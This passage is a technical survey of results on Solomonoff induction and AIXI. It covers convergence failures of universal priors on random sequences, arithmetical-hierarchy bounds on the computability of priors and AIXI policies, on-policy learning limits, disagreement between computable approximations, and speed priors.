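No such proof could cover every universal prior. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal semimeasure whose predictions fail to converge on a sequence α that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. They choose the symbols of α one at a time, writing 0 in position n if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. Because M is a semimeasure, whenever the string with 0 gets more than 2⁻ⁿ, the string with 1 gets less. So M never gives a beginning of α more probability than a fair coin does, which makes α random.

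A program can approach α from one side. As its lower bounds on M rise, some of its provisional 0s turn into 1s, and the provisional sequence only moves later in alphabetical order. One can therefore define an enumerable semimeasure ν that assigns the same probabilities as a fair coin to strings before α and probability zero to strings after it. Wherever α continues with 0, a 1 would give a string after α, so ν predicts 0 with certainty.

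A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is universal because it contains M with a positive weight. But wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, at about a quarter of all positions, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, when the correct value is 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik also showed that every universal semimeasure converges on some sequences that are not random for the measure being predicted. So the textbook's claim that the random sequences are exactly those on which M converges is wrong in both directions.

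They also found a prior, W, that does converge to μ on every random sequence. W is an enumerable mixture of the computable measures and of approximations that behave almost like measures up to some length and are zero on all longer strings. As the sequence grows, more of these approximations become zero, and W approaches the mixture of the computable measures alone, which converges to μ on every random sequence. W does not dominate all enumerable semimeasures, so it is not universal in Levin's sense, but it does dominate every computable measure, which is enough for the bound on the expected error.

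For a forecaster who believes the source is a computable measure, W thus has an advantage over M, but the guarantees on its speed of convergence are weaker. W's weights fall off faster than M's, so its bound on the expected error is larger. On individual random sequences, Hutter and Muchnik could not prove any rate at which W converges to the mixture of measures.

### Every universal mixture fails

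Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. The problem is therefore not limited to the earlier failing prior, which was an artificial blend, and no choice of universal machine avoids it.

Their simpler theorem shows that the mixture M loses too much probability. Define α from M as before, and let ν equal M on every string whose 1s all stand where the rule for α gives a 1, and zero on all other strings. This ν is an enumerable semimeasure, so it has some weight in M, and because it equals M along α, its share of M never shrinks. At each 0 in α, ν gives 1 no probability, so it loses whatever probability M doesn't give to 0. M therefore loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability infinitely often, and its predictions for 0 and 1 can't both tend to ½.

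Lattimore and Hutter show, with a longer argument, that M's probability for the actual next symbol does not tend to ½. If it did, α could be compressed, and a random sequence can't be. This rules out the possibility that M loses probability only on the symbols that don't occur.

The coin-flip priors are exactly the universal mixtures, so Solomonoff's prior fails to converge on some random sequence for every choice of universal machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, which proved this equivalence, also shows that some universal semimeasures are not mixtures. Every mixture gives each string more probability than its two one-symbol extensions combined. One can remove this gap at the first symbol by giving 0 and 1 probability ½ each and halving a universal semimeasure on all longer strings. The result is still universal but is no longer a mixture. From the third symbol on, it predicts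 exactly as the original semimeasure did, so it does not avoid the convergence failure. When Lattimore and Hutter wrote, it was not known whether any universal semimeasure outside the mixtures converges on all random sequences.

Lattimore and Hutter cite Miyabe's theorem that every universal semimeasure does converge on the 2-random sequences, which pass even the randomness tests that use a halting oracle. The sequence α is not 2-random, because a program with the oracle can compute it.

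*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the failures from the fair coin to every computable measure that keeps the probability of each next symbol between some ε > 0 and 1 − ε. For each such measure, Saarinen constructs a universal semimeasure that fails on a random sequence. Saarinen states the theorem for one semimeasure that covers all these measures, but the proof constructs a different one for each. Saarinen also shows that, for each of these measures, every universal mixture fails on some random sequence, though only in the sense of Lattimore and Hutter's simpler theorem, which counts the probabilities of both symbols. It remains open whether the mixtures also fail on the symbols that actually occur when the source is not a fair coin, and whether either result holds without the restriction to ε.

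## How computable Solomonoff induction and AIXI are

The convergence theorems concern predictions that are only approximable, since the quotient of two rising lower bounds can fall as well as rise. A short argument that Sterkenburg published in 2016 shows that no program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to the prediction itself. If such a program existed, it could be used to build a sequence by adding 0s until its lower bound on the probability of another 0 exceeds ½, then adding a 1, and repeating. Each 1 is eventually added, because M's probability for another 0 would approach 1 if the 0s continued forever. The whole construction is computable, so M's probability for each successive symbol should also approach 1. But M gives every added 1 a probability below ½, which is a contradiction. Leike and Hutter had proved the same result in 2015 by a longer route. No program can produce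 converging upper bounds either, because predicting a whole string x from the start amounts to computing M(x), and having both upper and lower bounds on M(x) would make M estimable.

### Levels above the approximable

Some variants of M and some versions of AIXI are not even approximable, so Hutter's four levels can't be used to compare them. The *arithmetical hierarchy* adds higher levels. It classifies yes-or-no questions, here whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction q. The question is Σ₁ if a program can confirm every yes, Π₁ if a program can confirm every no, and Δ₁ if both hold. Programs with a halting oracle define Σ₂, Π₂ and Δ₂ in the same way. A stronger oracle, which decides whether programs that use the halting oracle halt, gives Σ₃, Π₃ and Δ₃, and so on.

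Apart from the borderline case f(x) = q, estimable functions are Δ₁, enumerable functions are Σ₁, and approximable functions are Δ₂. Ordinary programs cannot approach anything beyond Δ₂, even in the limit. Leike and Hutter therefore require any useful ideal of learning or acting to be Δ₂. They classify four versions of Solomonoff's prior as follows.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Prediction after a string |
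|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁, not Δ₁ | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ |
| M_norm | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ |
| Measure mixture | Π₂, not Δ₂ | Δ₃, not Σ₂ or Π₂ |
| Measure mixture, normalized | Δ₃, not Σ₂ or Π₂ | Δ₃, not Σ₂ or Π₂ |

The *measure mixture* counts only the programs that print forever. Its value for x is the limit, as n grows, of the total probability that M gives to all extensions of x by n symbols. A program that stops after k symbols contributes nothing to longer strings, so the limit excludes it. The result is a measure, up to a constant factor.

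This cleaning makes the prior harder to compute. A program counts towards M(x) once it has printed x, which an observer can see by running it. To count towards the measure mixture, it must also keep printing symbols forever. A halting oracle can determine whether the program ever prints an nth symbol. One missing symbol excludes the program, but no finite number of checks can confirm that it prints forever. So even with the oracle, a user can compute only decreasing upper bounds on the prior.

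To prove that no better method exists, Leike and Hutter build a special universal machine. On the input 11110, it prints 11110 and then adds a 0 each time a certain test program prints a symbol. Inputs that begin with 0 run an ordinary universal machine, half of them with the output inverted, so they contribute equally to 11110 and its inverse, 00001. The measure mixture therefore gives the two strings equal probability if the test program stops printing, and probabilities that differ by 2⁻⁵ if it prints forever. The machine has a similar input for every test program. Guesses that converged to the measure mixture would therefore reveal in the limit which programs print forever, but this question is Π₂ and not Δ₂.

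The proof covers only machines built in this way, so the measure mixture could be easier to compute on others. The proof also does not rule out every prior made only of measures, since the mixture of the computable measures mentioned earlier is such a prior and is approximable.

### Ties and survival

AIXI receives rewards between 0 and 1. Its mixture ξ covers all enumerable environments, which are semimeasures over observations and rewards that take the agent's actions as input. A *policy* fixes an action for every possible history. A policy's value is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted to keep the sum finite. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value under ξ.

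If two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.6, a program whose estimates converge will eventually rank them correctly and keep that ranking. If both are worth exactly 0.7, their estimates may keep switching order forever. Either action would do, but the program can't determine that the values are equal. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that a policy that breaks ties by a fixed rule can be found one level above the values in the arithmetical hierarchy.

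An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this problem. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is always within ε of the best possible. With an oracle strong enough to estimate the values, a program can estimate each action's value to a fixed precision, choose the action with the highest estimate and halt. The tolerated loss must shrink over time, for instance by half at each step, or the losses could add up to more than ε.

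The other difficulty comes from semimeasures. Hutter's 2005 *iterative* definition of value adds up the probability-weighted rewards of histories that last until time m, then lets m grow without limit. It leaves out every reward in a history that ends before m. In effect, the agent acts as if it will survive forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The iterative value is higher for the second action, although its total reward is a hundredth as large.

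The *recursive* definition counts each reward when it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. Rewards are never negative, so the running total can only grow with m, and a program can approach it from below. Dividing by the probability of the history so far gives an approximable value. The iterative total can also fall as histories end, so its limit is only Π₂, for the same reason as the measure mixture.

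### Which versions of AIXI are approximable

The following levels are upper bounds that hold on every universal machine. A policy of the stated kind exists at the given level, but one that is easier to compute might exist.

| Definition of value | Horizon | Optimal AIXI | ε-optimal AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Infinite, discounted | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| Iterative | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Recursive | Infinite or fixed | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

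For comparison, if the environment is a known computable measure and the discounting is computable, a program can compute an ε-optimal policy. It ignores rewards so distant that together they could change the value by less than ε/2, and plans for the finite period before them.

The abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* states without qualification that AIXI is not approximable, but the proof is for the iterative definition with an infinite, discounted horizon and a specially constructed universal machine. In that case, not even an ε-optimal policy with ε = 1/9 is approximable.

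The construction gives a large weight to an environment that imitates ξ until a signal specifies a program. The agent then chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of ½ at every step forever. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the environment reaches step m only if the specified program prints at least m symbols. Under the iterative definition, the second action has value 1 if the program prints forever and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the mixture has too little weight to reverse the ranking, and the two values always differ by at least 1/8. A policy within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose correctly, and its choices reveal which programs print forever. The recursive definition would also count the rewards received before the environment ended, so the value would no longer jump between 0 and 1.

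With the recursive definition, an ε-optimal AIXI is approximable on every universal machine. An exactly optimal one is uncomputable on every machine and at most Δ₃, which leaves open whether it can be approximable. The paper describes an enumerable environment in which the optimal recursive policy is not approximable if ties always go to a designated action. This difficulty comes from the tie-breaking rule, since the other action is never worse in that environment and a policy that always takes it is optimal and trivial to compute.

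In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter sharpened the result for values by proving that the recursive value, calculated from the start, is enumerable if rewards are nonnegative and can be zero. This does not lower the level of the ε-optimal policy, because one can never tell from two rising lower bounds which action is better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. That description fits the values better than the actions, because the preferred action can still switch from the better one to the worse while the bounds on the values improve.

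Wyeth and Hutter also show that missing probability in the recursive value can be read as ignorance about what follows instead of as death. The agent then assumes the worst. Both readings give the same value if the worst possible reward is 0. Otherwise, the best action can depend on the reading. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the environment before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always taking the safe action has value 1. Always taking the risky one has value 2/3 if the missing probability means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance and every reward is known to be at least 1.

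AIXI's mixture covers only enumerable environments, so an opponent as complex as AIXI may fall outside it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use a *reflective oracle* to construct a class of strategies that avoids this problem. The oracle answers questions about the output of programs that may themselves consult it, and it can answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents the usual diagonal contradiction. The class contains every computable strategy. For every reasonable prior over the class, it also contains a strategy that is exactly optimal under that prior. All of these strategies are approximable, so exact optimality doesn't always require a level above Δ₂.

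### What an agent learns from its own actions

The convergence guarantee holds only *on-policy*, meaning for the history that the agent's own actions produce. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of ½, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the hypothesis that another action would yield a reward of 1 forever and 0.6 to the hypothesis that it would lead to zero rewards forever. The untried action has an expected reward of 0.4 per step, so the agent keeps taking the safe one. Its predictions are perfect, and nothing it observes changes the probabilities of the two hypotheses, even if the better one is true.

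On-policy convergence is still enough to prove that no AIXI is computable. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Another program could then simulate it and run an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows the policy and reward 1 forever once it deviates. This environment is computable, so it has positive weight w in the mixture. As AIXI followed its policy and received no reward, its expected value would converge to 0 and eventually fall below w. But the environment fits the history perfectly, so its weight would still be at least w. Deviating would then be worth at least w, which contradicts the policy's optimality.

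According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI fails to approach optimal behaviour because it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds phases in which the agent seeks information instead of reward. In every computable stochastic environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible on average over time. BayesExp relies on exactly optimal policies, which are not approximable in general. Leike and Hutter obtain an approximable agent with the same guarantee by using ε-optimal policies instead and letting ε shrink.

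### Approximations that need not agree

A practical predictor needs a computable approximation to M, and different approximations need not converge to one another. Neth argues that this undermines the usual defence of Solomonoff prediction, which answers two complaints separately. The first complaint is that M depends on the choice of universal machine. After a long run of 0s, for example, one version may expect another 0 and a different version a 1. Defenders reply that the versions dominate each other, so by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins their predictions converge with probability 1. The second complaint is that M is uncomputable, and defenders reply that programs can approximate it.

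By the diagonal argument, every computable measure p gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another computable measure might give the same sequence probability ½. If the data follow that sequence, the second measure's probability that they always will approaches 1 while p's stays at zero, so their disagreement approaches its maximum. Neth cites a more general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event and another gives it zero, the first also gives positive probability to this kind of polarization.

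One reply is to accept only approximations that rule out the same events. Neth answers that these approximations would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, an assumption that Solomonoff prediction was meant to avoid. Another reply is that M remains the agent's real prior and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it can presumably represent and act on only a computable one.

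Spending more computing time as the data accumulate, so that the approximation keeps improving, does not help either. If a program sets the schedule, the successive predictions form one computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it.

Two computable priors that both dominate the true source converge to its probabilities, and therefore to each other. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them does not dominate the source. Neth's objection therefore counts against computable priors as universal predictors, but not against using them on a restricted class. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that no universal prediction method exists.

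### Priors that penalize slow programs

A speed prior restricts the class by favouring what programs can compute quickly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs that print x and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as one extra bit. Schmidhuber's original speed prior, S_Fast, has 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)), up to a constant factor, so each extra bit divides the weight by four.

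The time penalty gives a bound on the error, which M lacks, because the most that a program can still contribute shrinks with every step it runs without printing x. In phase k, the algorithm runs each program of length ℓ ≤ k for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. After phase k, the part of the sum still missing is at most 2⁻ᵏ for S_Fast and 2/(k+1) for S_Kt. Getting the error below one in a million thus takes 20 phases for S_Fast and about two million for S_Kt, and each phase takes more than twice as many steps as the one before. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the string for S_Fast and doubly exponentially for S_Kt.

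S_Kt has a weaker form of M's guarantee for every measure that a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. It dominates each of these measures with a factor that shrinks as the string's length n grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial in n. The total relative entropy depends on the logarithm of this factor, so it grows at most in proportion to log n, whereas M's stays bounded. On a sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, S_Kt makes at most on the order of log n errors.

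S_Fast satisfies the same error bound on such sequences, but Filan and colleagues could not extend the bound to random sources. S_Fast penalizes length more heavily, which in effect squares the true probability in the dominance bound and so adds the source's entropy to the bound on the relative entropy. For a fair coin, this adds one bit per toss, which makes the bound useless.

Neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, the diagonal construction would yield a polynomial-time sequence on which a predictor based on the approximation is wrong at every step, contradicting the theorem's bound of about log n errors. Like M, a speed prior is harder to compute than the sources it learns. On a sequence computable in polynomial time, however, S_Fast takes polynomial time, while S_Kt takes exponential time.

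In 1989, Vovk proposed another compromise, which fixes limits on the source's running time and description length in advance. The resulting predictor runs in polynomial time but learns only the sources within those limits. S_Kt needs no such limits, and Filan and colleagues regard it as more general, but it takes too long to compute to be practical.
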